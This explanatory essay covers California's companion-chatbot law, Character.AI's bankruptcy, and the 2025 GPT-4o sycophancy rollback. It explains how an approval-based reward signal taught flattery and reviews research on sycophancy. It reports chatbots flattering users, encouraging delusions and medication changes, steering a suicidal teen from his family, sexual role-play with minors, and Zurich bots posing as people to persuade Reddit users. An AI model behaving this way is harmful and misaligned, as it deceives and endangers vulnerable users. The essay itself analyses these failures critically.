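Hard Fork's *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (17 October 2025) discusses a new California law, SB 243. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of self-harm, and to report to the state on how often they refer people to crisis services. Chatbots must also disclose that they are AI, and the law restricts sexually explicit material for minors. These rules address several of the faults Roose and Segall found, but a procedure can still fail, as Character.AI's pop-up did when they tried it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since analysed a bill that would strengthen the protections for minors.

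Character.AI went further than the law required. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. According to a summary of Hard Fork's *Character.AI’s Teen Chatbot Crackdown + Elon Musk Groks Wikipedia* (2025), the hosts considered this a dramatic step but didn't expect the rest of the industry to follow at once. Character.AI was already in decline after its founders left, so it had less to lose than a growing rival. The company said fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, a figure that depends on children giving their real age.

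When Roose wrote his column in 2024, the defective-design theory had not yet won in court against a social media company. By 3 April 2026 there had been two jury verdicts against platforms, and the hosts discussed them and what they might mean for chatbots. The Florida ruling suggests that a case against a chatbot company could at least reach a jury. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Garcia's case, which could have tested the argument, had ended three months before that discussion.

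### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The settlement amount is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published by the company on 2 December, named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, at a little over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

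The buyer had existed for less than three weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that Character.AI tried to keep secret that the buyer was backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, until the judge insisted on disclosure. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of users' chats. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

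The company says the app will keep running and the new owner will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. That promise can protect only children the company can identify, and a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date would pass for an adult. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due in December.

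## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of 2025

On 25 April 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and improved its "intelligence and personality". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some soon began posting its compliments online. When Roose asked whether he was one of the smartest and most interesting people alive, ChatGPT told him he was among the most intellectually vibrant people it had ever interacted with. In *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery*, the 2 May episode of The New York Times' Hard Fork, Newton gave a more worrying example. A user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey, and it replied that it was proud of them.

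By Sunday 27 April, Altman had conceded that the last few updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day, and on Tuesday 29 April it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin", but it was the only explanation the hosts had. OpenAI's much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out the same day as the episode, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

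### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The score combines several reward signals, for things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In its first post, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the April update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

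Those ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said fresher training data and changes to memory may also have contributed.

A model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a user shows ChatGPT a weak short story and asks whether to send it to a magazine. A candid answer names two problems with the plot and scores 8 out of 10 for quality but 5 for user approval. A flattering answer calls the story brilliant and scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If *w* is the weight on approval, each answer's total score is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

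| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Flattering |

The answers and their scores stay the same, but the winning answer changes once the weight passes about 0.43. A small change in the weight can therefore push the model towards flattery, and training repeats that push over many conversations. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it used.

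The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who received the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a less flattering account. Four employees said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel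 to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted when it wrote that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI can't claim that nobody knew how to build one. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was among those Altman had just called too sycophantic. It didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the most blatant flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

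### The argument of the 2 May episode

The hosts saw the update as part of a wider problem and linked it to two other stories from that week. One was Jeff Horwitz's investigation for The Wall Street Journal, which found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexually explicit role-play with users whose accounts identified them as minors. Some did so in celebrity voices that Meta had licensed. According to Roose's summary of the report, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives had argued for looser limits on such chats. Meta told Newton that minors very rarely had these conversations, and it added protections shortly before the story came out.

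Newton also played a clip in which Zuckerberg said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. Zuckerberg thought chatbots probably wouldn't replace in-person relationships. Newton agreed that they could help with loneliness, but he took the remarks as a company describing a market for a dozen digital friends per lonely person.

The other story was that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted comments by AI bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The bots posed as real people, including a male survivor of statutory rape. They earned more than 130 of the points that users award to someone who changes their mind, and the researchers concluded that the bots were far more persuasive than human commenters. Roose thought the experiment's ethics were suspect but found its result more interesting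 than the controversy over it. Reddit threatened the researchers with legal action, according to The New York Times' reading list for the episode.

Newton said the stories showed AI systems learning to manipulate people, whether by flattering them or by finding whatever is most likely to change their minds, but the stories are less alike than that suggests. The Zurich bots used false identities to argue with people who had asked for disagreement, so they are evidence about covert persuasion, not sycophancy. Meta's problem was closer to the Setzer case, which Roose brought up, because a company had let children use companions without adequate safeguards, and that can happen without a faulty reward signal.

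Meta and OpenAI do share a business motive. Roose argued that chatbots would by default be optimised for engagement, as social media had been, and that at Meta the same person, Zuckerberg, was making the decisions again. He noticed that the week's news had alarmed both child-safety advocates and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. The researchers saw an early sign that companies were instead training models to hold people's attention.

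### Whether people prefer flattery

Newton said that in blind tests a majority of people choose the model that praises them. He didn't name a study, but later experiments mostly support him. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, who either imagined being in the wrong in a dispute or discussed a real dispute of their own. People rated answers that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that didn't, and were 13% more inclined to return to the model. Those who discussed their own disputes with the sycophantic model also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

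These experiments compared approval with disapproval, and most people would rather not be scolded by a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

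In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Making a chatbot more flattering doesn't always make people like it more, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about topics such as investments and public policy. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Those who used the more sycophantic chatbot rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also found that making GPT-5.4-mini more flattering than usual didn't raise its ratings. When they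 told it to put accuracy first, people found it less respectful and less satisfying.

Ordinary chatbots, then, already seem to flatter people about as much as people like. That may explain why HH did well in its A/B test and then became a joke. People may well enjoy a single compliment, but it means less once they see online that ChatGPT has called many other people geniuses.

Conlon and Schwardmann also complicate the hosts' assumption that flattery leads people astray. Their ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it. Yet people who talked to it were, on average, less committed to their first inclination than people who decided alone, and gave more accurate answers where there was a right one. The chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, though in the more sycophantic version the two roughly cancelled out. Dividing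 up an investment portfolio is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where people's egos are involved.

### Whether companies were chasing engagement

Roose said he could "totally imagine" flattery winning OpenAI's A/B tests, and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said it had. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly was an important measure for the ChatGPT team. That October, the team's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked from his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

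OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company wanted to help users reach their goals, and that it tracked whether they returned as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That is partly fair, since people do return to tools they find useful. But return rates don't show whether people come back for help or for praise, and in the case of HH, testers had warned the company that it might be praise.

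OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, though its own test suggested that the model would bring people back more often. Other companies' models do not show the steady drift towards flattery that one would expect from Roose's comparison with social media. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but they found no significant increase in this tendency among models released since 2024. Roose was right about the pressure on OpenAI, but a company does not always give in to it.

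### Newton's remedy

Newton recommended custom instructions, a setting that lets users tell a chatbot in plain English how to treat them. He told his chatbot not to flatter him and to tell him the truth. Such instructions can work. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini and found that a short, direct ban on flattery and on agreeing with false premises worked better than more elaborate instructions in seven of them. Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. Its accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions and 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy first.

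The effect of telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic varies widely between models. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), this instruction barely affected how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged disputes between the user and someone else, but it made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. A person who follows Newton's advice could end up with a chatbot that unfairly finds fault with them.

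Rephrasing a claim as a question may help more. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested three models on the same claims phrased as questions and as statements. The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions and 24 percentage points more in response to the statements, and they agreed most readily when users said they were convinced. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked much better than telling it not to be sycophantic. So "Is my landlord cheating me?" should get a more honest answer than "I'm convinced my landlord is cheating me."

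Both methods work only if the user suspects a problem. Roose and Newton did, but someone who believes ChatGPT has revealed a hidden truth about the universe has no reason to ask it to agree less, so only the company can protect that person, by changing the default.

### Delusions, the Raine case and the return of GPT-4o

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the Times on people in that position. In an excerpt selected by Longreads, ChatGPT told a Mr Torres, who had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) reports that the chatbot also told him to stop taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and to take more ketamine.

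By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These case reports don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, because some people will become psychotic while using any product with hundreds of millions of users. But the chat logs can show that ChatGPT encouraged delusions when it should have questioned them.

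Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died the following month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their lawyers said they would prove that the company had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, Fortune, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

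Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the HH update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His case suggests that the dangers of GPT-4o were not limited to the four days that made it notorious. It also differs from Sewell Setzer's because ChatGPT referred Adam to a crisis line, but it then undercut that advice by steering him away from the people closest to him.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of users' mental health based on a sample of conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company had found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimates don't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, since many would have been ill or lonely anyway. OpenAI also took the sample after August, when it had replaced GPT-4o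 with the less validating GPT-5, so the figures don't show how users were doing in the spring.

Users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hard Fork covered the outcry. OpenAI decided to bring GPT-4o back, and the Center for Humane Technology (2025) included this reversal in its background reading on the Raine case. In October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could choose a friendlier personality for the newer model.

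Some of the users who protested may have missed only the model's warmth, not its habit of agreeing with them. But OpenAI now faced public demand for the model whose behaviour had embarrassed it in April, and a company that relies on user feedback will find that hard to ignore.

### Sycophancy in current models

The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. How often the latest models are sycophantic depends heavily on the test. On one set of opinion questions, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight widely used models over five messages to endorse something doubtful, such as manipulating data before a performance review, and the models tended to give in.

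The same models would probably give in less often in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that another model had already failed. They scored warmth separately, so models did not lose marks for sympathising with users. When they told models to put accuracy first, some became cold and dismissive. Like most researchers in this field, they used another AI model as the judge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that researchers often do not check such judges against what people would consider sycophantic.

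The best figures on sycophancy in everyday use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

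Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%). Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios for its next models. It then had Claude Opus 4.7 continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic evaluated its own product, using another version of Claude as the grader, and it changed too much else between the two models to tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.
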